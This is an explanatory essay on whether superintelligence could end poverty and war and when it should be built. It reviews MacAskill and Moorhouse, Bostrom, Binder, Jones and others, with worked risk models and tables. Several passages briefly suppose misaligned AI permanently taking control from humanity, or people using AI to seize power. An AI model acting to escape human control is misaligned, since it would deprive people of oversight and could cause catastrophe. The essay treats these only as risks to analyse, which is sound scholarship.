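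The owners of AI would then have to give up part of their income, or governments would have to take it. Amodei suggests taxes on AI companies or capital gains to pay for a basic income, and accounts that would give everyone a share of capital. He and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. But a national tax normally goes to the nation's own citizens, and most AI companies are American. For developing countries, his June essay offers little more than the hope that a coalition of democracies will coordinate to bring them AI's benefits.

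The sums would be manageable. Amodei imagines AI and related companies earning about $3 trillion a year in revenue, with a market value of about $30 trillion. About a tenth of that revenue would cover the $304 billion. Alternatively, the owners could put a fifth of their shares, worth $6 trillion, into a permanent fund for the world's poorest people, which would yield $300 billion a year at a return of 5 per cent. Ordinary accountants could run the fund, but it would be hard to persuade the shareholders, or the American government, to hand over the shares.

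### What a perfect mediator could do about war

Ending war does not have a price in the way that ending poverty does. Fearon's two main causes of war are private information and promises that nobody can enforce, and AI might help more with the first. Two governments could each tell a trusted AI how strong they are and what they would accept, and it could propose a settlement without revealing either side's secrets.

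AI has shown some ability to mediate disagreements. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Science* that an AI had drafted joint statements for small groups of British people who disagreed about politics. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The result may not apply to wars, where the two sides have armies and people have lost relatives to the other side.

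Human mediation shows both how much this could achieve and what its limits are. In December 1978 Argentina was about to attack Chile over three small islands near Cape Horn. Pope John Paul II sent an envoy, both governments accepted his mediation, and war was prevented. Chile accepted the settlement the Pope proposed in 1980, but Argentina's military rulers did not want it and refused. The two countries signed a treaty only in 1984, after the junta had fallen.

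Sudan's war is a harder case. In early 2023 the army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, were negotiating over how to merge. The army wanted to finish within two years, and the paramilitaries wanted ten. Even if each leader had known the other's exact strength, whoever gave up control of his soldiers first would have had only the other's word to protect him. Fighting broke out that April. An AI that monitored barracks and reported cheating immediately might make such a merger safer, but someone with troops would still have to act on its reports.

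Some leaders also benefit from war. In *Why We Fight* (2022), the economist Christopher Blattman adds to Fearon's reasons for war that some leaders don't suffer the harm it does, and that some people value vengeance, glory or a sacred cause for its own sake. Better information doesn't remove these motives, and a superintelligent adviser might even help a warlord profit more from fighting.

### Would abundance bring peace?

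AI might reduce war indirectly by reducing poverty. Civil wars are more common in poor countries. In 2004, Edward Miguel and colleagues found that when poor rainfall cut African countries' economic growth by five percentage points, the chance of civil conflict the following year rose by half. Later researchers disputed the size of this effect. Reducing poverty would not prevent wars that poverty did not cause, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

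The effect of new wealth on violence also depends on its source. In a 2013 study of Colombian districts, Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas found that violence rose in coffee-growing districts when the price of coffee fell, because wages fell too and joining an armed group became relatively more attractive. In oil-producing districts, violence rose when the price of oil rose, because there was more to steal. Oil wells and data centres need few workers compared with coffee farms, so AI wealth that stays with the owners could give armed groups more to fight over without raising the wages of people who might join them.

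Superintelligence could also end war by force. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to become so strong that its rivals see no point in fighting it, and to offer them a share of the benefits if they cooperate. He believes a country three years behind in AI could be as helpless as medieval swordsmen against Second World War marines. If he is right, such a coalition could probably stop most wars between states. But everyone else would have to trust it to stay democratic and keep sharing the benefits, and rivals would have reason to act before it became unbeatable.

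### "Not a sustainability strategy"

In 2007 the futurist Jamais Cascio warned that the singularity is "not a sustainability strategy". The warning also applies to poverty and war. A government that waits for superintelligence to end poverty is relying on it being built, staying under control, and belonging to someone generous. If any of these conditions fails, poor people will have waited for nothing, whereas cash payments could begin next year with existing technology.

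Governments have had the money to end extreme poverty for years and have not used it. If politics is the obstacle, a technology that needs less political goodwill may achieve more than further appeals to conscience. The strongest example is the worldwide smallpox campaign that began in 1967, which cost about $300 million over more than a decade. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported it during the Cold War, and it succeeded in countries that remained very poor. The vaccine was cheap, kept well in the heat and protected people for years, so the campaign could work without a fairer or more peaceful world. Superintelligence might provide many more tools like that, and a single philanthropist could pay to end extreme poverty if it cut the yearly cost from $304 billion to $3 billion.

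This answers Cascio well for diseases and partly for poverty. A foundation could pay for cheap seeds or solar panels without asking every government to agree. But people could stop vaccinating against smallpox once the virus was no longer circulating, whereas families can fall back into poverty after a bad harvest and generals can break a truce.

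## Which problems cannot be left for superintelligence to solve?

If superintelligence arrives soon, it will make some of today's work pointless, because it will do the same work better. Other work can only be done before it arrives. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, propose a way to distinguish the two.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against what they call the "all or nothing" view, which they consider common among people who expect superintelligence. On this view, nobody needs to prepare for anything except alignment, because if alignment fails, humanity permanently loses control to its machines, and if it succeeds, people can use superintelligence to solve all their other problems. As examples, they cite essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky and by Beth Barnes, the founder of METR.

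This view implies that work on war and poverty is a distraction until superintelligence exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that alignment is vital, but argue that some problems will arrive before an aligned superintelligence can help, and that some solutions will no longer be available by then.

### A century in ten years

Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the computing power available for running AI was growing 2.5-fold a year and that the efficiency of AI models was growing tenfold, which together multiply AI's research effort by 25 every year. If humans and AI each contributed 100 units of research in one year, humans would contribute 104 the next year and AI would contribute 2,500. Discoveries would grow more slowly than effort if ideas become harder to find, but they still think AI will probably produce a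 century of technological progress in less than a decade.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes a scenario in which everything from 1925 to 2025 happens in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb explodes about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and astronauts land on the moon in mid-1929.

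If events since 1925 had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have begun in late 1928 and lasted 31 hours. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Nikita Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. If the Americans had still needed 12 hours to process one of Khrushchev's letters, that would have taken more than a third of the crisis. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

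MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technological change will speed up tenfold but people won't think or negotiate any faster. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course. But while AI can add millions of researchers, it can't make a president's brain work faster or shorten the time rivals need to learn to trust each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the result to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

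Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020 American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. One possible reason is a rule that requires at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings, a period that faster laboratory work could not have shortened.

Faster technology would not shorten every crisis this much, since ships would still need days to reach Cuba. But technology did cause some of the time pressure in 1962, because American officials wanted to act before the Soviet missiles were ready to fire. If machines could have installed the missiles in a tenth of the time, Kennedy would have had less time to think without being able to think any faster.

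### When a problem can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that many problems can wait. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, they see limited value in spending more on it now, because the extra effort matters only until the AI arrives. They would also leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later, since they expect it to come late in an intelligence explosion.

A problem cannot wait if it arrives before superintelligence can help. For example, people might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. A more capable AI could not later restore the old balance of power, because the AI would belong to the people who had seized control.

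A problem also cannot wait if the chance to act on it ends before superintelligence arrives. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that could influence how many armed drones they build later. New agreements on outer space are likely by about 2027, and the last major one has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much.

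Good ideas for treaties can take years too. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of the United States and the Soviet Union, which wanted to reduce their nuclear bombers. Eventually somebody thought of sawing the aircraft in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord says people come up with such ideas only after thinking about a problem for a long time.

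Finally, some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this uncertainty a "veil of ignorance", a term from the philosopher John Rawls. They suggest that the United States and China could agree now that whichever gets there first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits.

To see why both might sign, suppose that a country values a share x of the world's future power and wealth at √x, so that the first tenth matters more to it than the last. Suppose also that China has a 20 per cent chance of winning everything and the United States has an 80 per cent chance:

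| | Value of racing for everything | Value of a guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | √0.2 = 0.45 |
| United States | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 | √0.8 = 0.89 |

Both prefer the guaranteed shares. But once the United States has won, keeping everything is worth 1 to it and sharing is worth only 0.89, so it no longer has a selfish reason to share.

The deal also requires the two countries to be realistic about their chances. If each thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, neither will accept a share below 64 per cent (because √0.64 = 0.8), and no division can give both that much.

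Even a signed deal would face James Fearon's commitment problem, because each side could doubt that the other would keep its promises. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such promises credible would be very hard, and hope that AI could help. They also want to spread data centres and chip production across several democratic countries so that no one can take complete control, but this would hardly reassure China.

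The test assumes that an aligned superintelligence will eventually exist. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader, Greg Colbourn, objected that nobody has shown this is possible. If it is impossible, there will be no safe superintelligence to leave any problem to, and the most urgent preparation is whatever helps governments prevent an unsafe one.

### Six problems

The table applies the test to six problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples do not include extreme poverty or regional wars, so the results for those two are inferences from the test.

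| Problem | What can wait | What cannot wait | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disease awaiting a cure | Much of the search for new drugs | Care for people who are ill now | The drug search is their example; the need for care is an inference |
| Extreme poverty | Research that would take longer than building superintelligence | Cash, food and medicine | Inference |
| A regional war | New ways of monitoring a truce | A ceasefire and aid | Inference |
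| Great-power rivalry | A general reconciliation | A deal on sovereignty and sharing | The deal is their example; the rest is an inference |
| Power-sharing rules | Rules for settling other stars, if nobody sets out first | Limits on anyone taking complete control | Their examples |
| Slow institutions | Paperwork that AI could do quickly | Treaties, staff training and access to AI | The second column is an inference; the third is theirs |

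Even in curing a disease, only part of the work can wait for superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up drug development less than mathematics or computer science, because experiments take time. A health ministry might therefore leave the search for promising molecules to future AI but start building clinics and trial networks now.

Whether poverty can be left for superintelligence to solve depends on how soon other remedies would work. If superintelligence is five years away, cash payments that start next year would help people for four years before it arrives. A crop-breeding programme that needs ten years would help nobody in that time, and AI might then make it obsolete. But if the 811 million people in extreme poverty had to wait the five years, they would spend about 4 billion person-years in poverty, which superintelligence could not undo.

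Ending poverty first would probably do much less to make an intelligence explosion safer. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that richer societies spend more on safety and are less likely to go to war. But few of the poorest people live in the countries building the most advanced AI, and higher incomes in Sudan or Yemen would hardly make American or Chinese laboratories more careful. The reason to reduce poverty now is therefore the suffering it would prevent.

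The same is true of many regional wars. Five more years of organised violence at the 2025 rate would kill 1.2 million people. Superintelligence might eventually help to monitor a truce in Sudan, but it would come too late for the people killed before then. A war over Taiwan would be different because it could also bring the countries with the most advanced AI into direct conflict just as they needed to agree on limits on AI.

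Rules about power are urgent because support for them may not last. MacAskill and Moorhouse think nearly everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. But as it becomes clearer who stands to gain such power from AI, those people will do more to keep it. Part of the preparation is technical, and the first project in Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* is an independent organisation that would test the character of AI systems, including whether they refuse requests when they should, and hold developers to their own published standards.

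Institutions also determine whether anyone can use superintelligence for the other five problems. A government's security rules, for example, could forbid officials to consult it. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, British and American officials working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best publicly available AI models.

### Safety first, then reflection

Ord proposed a longer sequence in *The Precipice* (2020), which *What is existential security* quotes at length. He thought humanity should first reach existential security, in which the danger of existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) "is low and stays low". It should then carry out a "long reflection" on what kind of future is worth having, and only afterwards try to bring it about.

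Existential security requires more than getting through the present danger. If the risk stayed at 1 per cent a century, humanity would survive for another 100 centuries on average. If the risk fell by a tenth every century, from 1 per cent to 0.9, then 0.81 and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be just over 90 per cent. Ord thinks people need to build institutions that will take new dangers seriously, but don't need to foresee every future danger now.

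On this view, humanity must first deal with the risk of catastrophe, but it doesn't have to end all war or poverty. Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in an earlier paper on existential risks. He called a world war fought with conventional weapons "extremely horrible", but counted it as something humanity could eventually recover from (Bostrom 2002). This ranking makes sense to people who care mainly about the very long future, but those who put more weight on people alive now will find it hard to accept that a war killing millions comes second.

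Superintelligence may also arrive before existential security does. Developers would then have to decide what it should value before humanity had completed its long reflection. MacAskill, who promoted the idea of a long reflection with Ord, told 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society containing trillions of AI beings would look like. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he therefore proposes that humanity aim for an intermediate state from which it could still reach many good futures. His provisional list of what such a society would need includes material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to coordinate to avoid war. AI could help achieve much of this, so not all of it has to be in place before superintelligence arrives.

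Bostrom also doubted that governments could permanently stop a technology with large commercial potential, but he thought they could influence which technologies came first. His paper proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. Under this approach, biologists would develop vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors before anyone could make new biological weapons.

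Bostrom counted superintelligence as a protective technology, despite its dangers. He thought it could advise governments and help them build defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Superintelligence therefore comes early in the sequence, but alignment has to come before it as a protection. The principle is harder to apply to a technology such as surveillance, which can both protect people and threaten them.

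He called peace a worthy goal but wrote in 2002 that a million dollars could greatly increase research on existential risks, whereas the same money spent on world peace would be "like a drop in the ocean". He was judging where the next dollar would do most good, so his argument counts against a general campaign for peace more than against something as specific and cheap as a hotline.

### Glenn's case for governing AI first

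Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project think tank, argues that global governance has to come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve new problems about as well as people or better. In *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, he compares today's specialised AI to a child, AGI to a teenager and superintelligence to an adult. Parents have some control over a teenager but none over an adult, so they have to guide their child before adulthood. He likewise argues in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* that the initial conditions of AGI will determine whether the superintelligence that develops from it benefits humanity.

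The analogy is imperfect because an AGI, unlike a teenager, could rewrite its own code and run as thousands of copies. Glenn's argument about timing doesn't depend on the analogy. Governments need years to design and accept an international agreement, and AGI may arrive before the end of the decade.

Glenn chaired an expert panel on AGI for a council of former presidents of the United Nations General Assembly. According to The Millennium Project's *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), its members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue. Glenn wants the General Assembly to hold a session on AGI and consider four steps:

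- an observatory to follow research and warn governments of dangers;
- an international system for certifying that AGI is secure and trustworthy;
- a framework convention with different rules for different levels of risk, including limits that nobody may cross;
- a study of whether the UN should create an AGI agency.

According to The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, the proposals draw on a study in which 335 futurists, diplomats and AI experts from 65 countries assessed 40 possible regulations and five models of global governance. Glenn consulted widely, but the study doesn't show that the US or Chinese government would agree to the proposals.

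Glenn tells critics who call new UN bodies premature that innovation will continue while diplomats negotiate, so starting early does little harm. But these bodies may arrive too late if they take years to build. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and it came into being in July 1957. At that pace, an AGI agency proposed now would open in mid-2030. Glenn expects AGI to be harder to govern, because uranium "cannot re-write its own atomic code". Governments could probably set up an observatory sooner, because it would need much less agreement than a binding convention.

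The futurist David Wood, who conducted some of the interviews for Glenn's study, also wants people to act before the singularity. In *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), he warns that "once the singularity arrives, leverage is gone". But his priority is now to pause work on AI that could start improving itself, rather than to govern it as it arrives.

### Could early preparation be wasted or harmful?

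Preparation might be wasted if no intelligence explosion happens. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on* (2026) argues that people should treat AI as a normal technology unless there is a sharp break, such as AI that improves itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much preparation is inexpensive and that waiting for clear signs may be too late, just as home insurance must be bought before a fire. If a precaution would be worth 20 times its cost in an intelligence explosion, it is worth taking whenever the chance of an explosion is above 5 per cent. This is a good argument for training officials but a weaker one for expensive restrictions on research.

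Work done now might also be wasted because an intelligence explosion changes too much. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay addressed to campaigners for animals, argues that skills and policies suited to the world of 2026 have "an expiration date". Campaigners won't need policy expertise if AI knows more about policy than they do, and today's politics may have no force once AGI exists. If so, a law on sharing wealth might have no effect after a singularity. Early rules could still influence who is in charge when the singularity begins.

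*Which questions can't we punt* roughly guesses that AI will multiply the world's capacity for research on AI strategy by 100 in about five years, though it could take anywhere from 18 months to 15 years. Work that takes a year today would then take less than four days. The paper therefore argues that researchers should focus on decisions that people must make before that point, such as how to protect checks and balances, and postpone most work on laws for superintelligent agents or on dividing up the galaxy.

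MacAskill and Moorhouse would agree with much of this, but they want to start on space governance now because governments may soon set precedents. The disagreement is partly about research and partly about getting countries to consent. A later AI could draft a far better treaty between the United States and China, but it could not restore the uncertainty that once made both countries willing to sign.

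Acting early could do harm, which is a more serious risk than wasted effort. Putting all advanced AI into a single project might reduce the pressure to neglect safety, but MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that it could also give a few people too much power. They want leaders to be more aware of how much an intelligence explosion could change, but a leader who became convinced of this might race harder to develop AI. Early rules can also preserve mistakes. A space treaty that lasts 60 years can be valuable, but it becomes a burden if its drafters misunderstood the problem.

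To limit this danger, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest temporary norms and agreements that take effect only under certain conditions. Governments could agree in advance on what would count as the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half the work of machine-learning researchers, and some rules would apply only after that point. A rule that expires unless governments renew it would do less damage if it proved mistaken, but a country about to win the race could let it lapse.

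## Is it better to wait until the world is in better order?

Building superintelligence later would give humanity more time to prepare. But people face other dangers while they prepare, and many of those alive now would die before it arrived. If humanity could choose the date, the best one would depend on how dangerous it is to wait and how much safer the delay would make superintelligence.

### The case for hurrying

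I. J. Good opened his 1965 paper, written during the Cold War, by claiming that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1998 he said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction", according to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013).

Eliezer Yudkowsky also changed his mind. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999–2000), he feared that a future war fought with nanotechnology could wipe out the human race. He wanted to build a self-improving AI before such a war became possible, and set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005. He hoped politicians would not interfere. If governments tried to regulate AI, he was prepared to evade the rules, and he considered moving the project to Australia or China.

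The institute Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to carry out this plan is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. In 2025 he and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Yudkowsky's estimates of the dangers have changed more than his goal. The nanotechnological war did not come, and he now believes that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

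Others have wanted a singularity for the sake of the poor. *Writing feedback requested*, a post on the LessWrong forum, introduces a student's essay about Thomas Pogge, a German philosopher who works on ending poverty through better institutions. The student argued that Pogge and other anti-poverty activists should work on bringing about a positive singularity. This is an argument for changing what activists work on, and it supports hastening the singularity only if an earlier one would be about as likely to go well as a later one.

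### State risk and transition risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. For example, every year in which rivals aim nuclear missiles at each other brings another chance of war. Transition risk (Toby Ord's name for what Bostrom called step risk) comes from going through a change once, such as building the first superintelligence. Waiting exposes people to more state risk, but it can reduce transition risk if they use the time well.

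Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) turns this into a calculation. Let s be the yearly state risk, meaning the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than superintelligence. Let r be the transition risk, which starts at r₀ and falls at a rate k while researchers and governments prepare. If humanity launches superintelligence after t years, its chance of surviving both dangers is

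exp(−st) × (1 − r), where r = r₀ × exp(−kt)

The model assumes that a successful superintelligence ends state risk for good. One more year of waiting lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of about s, while the safer launch raises it by about kr/(1 − r). Waiting therefore pays as long as

kr / (1 − r) > s

Suppose transition risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its value each year, while state risk is 0.5 per cent a year. At first, a year of waiting raises the chance of surviving the transition by a factor of 0.05 × 0.2/0.8, or 1.25 per cent, while state risk lowers the overall chance of survival by 0.5 per cent. The yearly gain shrinks as the easy improvements run out. After about 16 years, transition risk is down to 9 per cent and the gain equals the loss. Launching then gives humanity about an 84 per cent chance of survival, compared with 80 per cent for an immediate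 launch. If state risk were above 1.25 per cent a year, waiting would never improve the chance of survival.

| State risk s | Yearly fall in transition risk k | Best wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 5% | None | 80% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 16 years | 84% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 14 years | 89% |
| 0.25% | 5% | 29 years | 89% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 60 years | 96% |

All these figures are illustrative, because nobody can measure r₀ or k. State risk from nuclear war is probably nearer the bottom of the table than the top, because the forecasts discussed earlier were already that low even though they concerned a war that humanity would survive. But state risk also includes engineered pandemics and other dangers that may be growing. Bostrom warns that AI just short of superintelligence could make the world more dangerous by spreading the ability to make biological weapons or by provoking a major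 war. A pause at that stage would mean waiting in an unusually dangerous period.

The young Yudkowsky's plan also makes sense in these terms. If nanotechnological war was likely within a decade or two, s was far too high to justify waiting. Today he puts r₀ close to 100 per cent, which justifies almost any wait as long as r falls.

### What peace and prosperity would change

Peace between the great powers would lower s, because a major war is one of the main state risks. In the table, halving s from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent raises the chance of survival from 84 to 89 per cent. It also lengthens the best wait from 16 to 29 years, because waiting is less dangerous in a safer world. Doubling k instead raises the chance of survival just as much, with a best wait of only 14 years. Peace might also raise k, if it allowed rivals to share safety research and inspect one another's laboratories.

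Peace could also lower transition risk directly by removing the pressure to launch first. Suppose that technical research has stalled, so only peace can make the launch safer, and that peace would cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent. With s at 0.5 per cent, humanity does better to wait if peace is certain to arrive within about 24 years. If peace has only an even chance of arriving by a set launch date, and humanity will launch then regardless, waiting is better only if that date is within about 12 years.

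Reducing poverty matters in this model only if it changes one of the same quantities. It might lower s a little by preventing civil wars, though few of them threaten humanity as a whole. It might raise k by producing more researchers, but only after a generation of better schooling. If ending extreme poverty somehow lowered transition risk from 20 to 19 per cent, that would justify a delay of two and a half years, but the World Bank does not expect extreme poverty to end nearly that soon.

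The calculation treats humanity as one decision-maker, but a government cares more about its own survival than about humanity's. Binder points out that a government threatened by nuclear war would therefore accept a higher transition risk. If k is 10 per cent and the risk to humanity is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity should wait until transition risk falls to about 1 per cent. A government that puts its own yearly chance of destruction at 1 per cent would go ahead when transition risk falls to 9 per cent.

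This can make even safety research dangerous. Suppose a published technique cuts the transition risk from 12 to 8 per cent. The frightened government would have held back at 12 per cent, but now it launches before more patient developers can reduce the risk to 1 per cent. Peace reduces this danger because a government that feels secure has less reason to launch early.

### Would richer societies buy more safety?

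Prosperity might also reduce risk because people who are already comfortable may give up some extra income to be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) used this idea in *Existential Risk and Growth* to argue that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely. Leopold Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to race for superintelligence.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument starts with state risk, the risk that comes with each year spent in a dangerous state. Suppose technology passes through a dangerous stage that lasts 50 years, with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of getting through is about 61 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance rises to about 78 per cent. If progress stopped halfway, the yearly risk would never fall, and catastrophe would eventually be almost certain. Trammell and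 Aschenbrenner also imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. Each year might be safer than now, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the last century again, and if such shocks kept happening, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

None of this helps unless the later stages are safer, and the argument that they are rests on wealth. As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. Governments that respond to this will spend a growing share of income on safety. Risk rises as dangerous technologies appear, then falls as safety spending catches up, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reviews several such models and finds that they appear consistent with the data.

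David Thorstad objected to an earlier version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. According to a summary of his argument, the worst risks come from technology rather than consumption, so consuming less would do little to reduce them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their revised model avoids this problem. In it, a society gives up consumption to ban risky processes or to pay for protection such as pandemic detection.

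A more serious objection is that countries may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they are, as a commenter pointed out in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. The United States is far richer than it was in 1962, yet its politicians talk about winning an AI race. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also allows that a lack of coordination could prevent risk from falling as societies become richer. Wealth may make people willing to spend money on safety, but they also need some assurance that their rivals will do the same.

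Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example in which faster progress is disastrous. In it, yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor. However fast technology grows, that factor shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the risks add up to a finite total and the chance of surviving for ever is about 14 per cent. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the yearly risk still falls, but so slowly that catastrophe is certain. The example is close to Akop Nazaretyan's fear that technology will advance faster than restraint, and to MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry that AI will speed up research but not diplomacy.

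The case for speed is also much weaker for transition risk, the danger that comes from developing a technology. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of building an AI with "unknown but immediate impact". If such an experiment is equally dangerous whenever anyone does it, hurrying changes only the date of the possible disaster. If doing several experiments at once is more dangerous than doing them one after another, hurrying increases the danger. According to a passage from the December 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate may in that case be limited but is still above zero, as long as there is any state risk. In their abstract for that version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that the safest rate "may easily be high".

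Even if wealth does make countries more careful, ending extreme poverty would not enrich the ones that are building the most advanced AI.

### People who would die while the world waits

The waiting model counts only whether humanity survives. It scores a wait in which nobody dies the same as one in which everyone now alive dies of old age and their descendants carry on. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom examines what date would be best for the people who exist now.

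He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he expects a superintelligence under human control to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left. If everybody kept the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect another 1,400. An immediate launch that kills everyone with probability x then increases average life expectancy if

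(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97 per cent. If superintelligence extended life by only 20 years, from 40 to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

When Bostrom allows safety to improve with time, the best launch date depends on much the same balance as before, except that s is now the yearly chance that an average person dies, which he sets at 2.5 per cent. Under his formula, an immediate launch is best if the starting risk is 20 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year. Waiting would be better only if the starting risk were above about 32 per cent. If the risk fell by 10 per cent a year, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* put the best wait at about eight months for a starting risk of 20 per cent and 9.4 years for one of 50 per cent.

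The two calculations give different results because they include different people. A 16-year wait raises humanity's chance of survival by 4 percentage points. That saves, on average, about 330 million of the 8.3 billion people now alive, but about a billion people would die during those 16 years at the present rate. Someone who counts only existing people, and believes that superintelligence would have saved most of that billion, should launch now, while someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent should wait.

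Bostrom does not claim to have settled which of them is right. He says the paper does not analyze the choice for someone who wants above all to avoid extinction, and in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he wrote that he would not argue that its stance is the correct one. In *Full Speed Ahead* (2026), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls the paper accelerationist and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reckoning he has more reason than most people to want an early launch, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

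Bostrom's advice is more cautious than his simplest model implies. He thinks safety research will advance fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then test the actual system and use it to help with the research. He therefore recommends an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to that point and then pausing for a few months to a few years before full deployment.

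This depends on developers being able to stop at the right moment. He thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a rival catches up. But he also observes that nobody clearly leads now and that any lead is a matter of months. Five years of peace between the United States and China might therefore help his plan more than five years of extra research, because peace would give the leading developer time to pause.

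### How much risk is prosperity worth?

Charles Jones, the economist whose growth model appeared earlier, asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for wealth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises consumption by a fraction g each year but also brings a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. People should keep using the AI as long as

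v < g/δ

For an average American, v is about 6. If AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year with a yearly risk of 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, so the AI is worth using until v rises to 10. If the risk is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, which is already below v, so people should switch the AI off at once.

How long it takes v to reach 10 depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. Under the standard assumption that doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount of satisfaction, people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If the value of extra money falls somewhat faster, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57 per cent more consumption and a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. Under this second assumption, Jones found that even a singularity that makes everyone infinitely rich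 at once would justify only about a 7 per cent risk.

Longer life changes the result because extra years can be as enjoyable as earlier ones, while extra wealth adds less and less enjoyment. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise from about 5 to 29 per cent in the version with fast growth. So the economic case for taking large risks, like Bostrom's, depends mainly on medicine. Ending war would add little to it, because organised violence caused only about one in every 250 deaths in 2025.

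Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, and he acknowledges that many would disagree. His model also leaves out safety research. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds it, and after a correction to the code in August 2025, pausing was the best choice in some cases. Growiec and Prettner found that a typical person would spend heavily on preventing extinction and in some cases would prefer never to build AI that carried this risk.

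### What the poor have to gain and lose

Bostrom and Jones both conclude that poor people should be more willing to gamble on AI than rich people. Bostrom argues that they have less to lose, more to gain and, on average, fewer years left. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore want superintelligence sooner. Jones argues that the same extra consumption benefits a poor person much more. In the cautious version of his model, an average American would begin using the AI only if the yearly risk were below 1.7 per cent, while for someone with half that income the threshold is 4 per cent.

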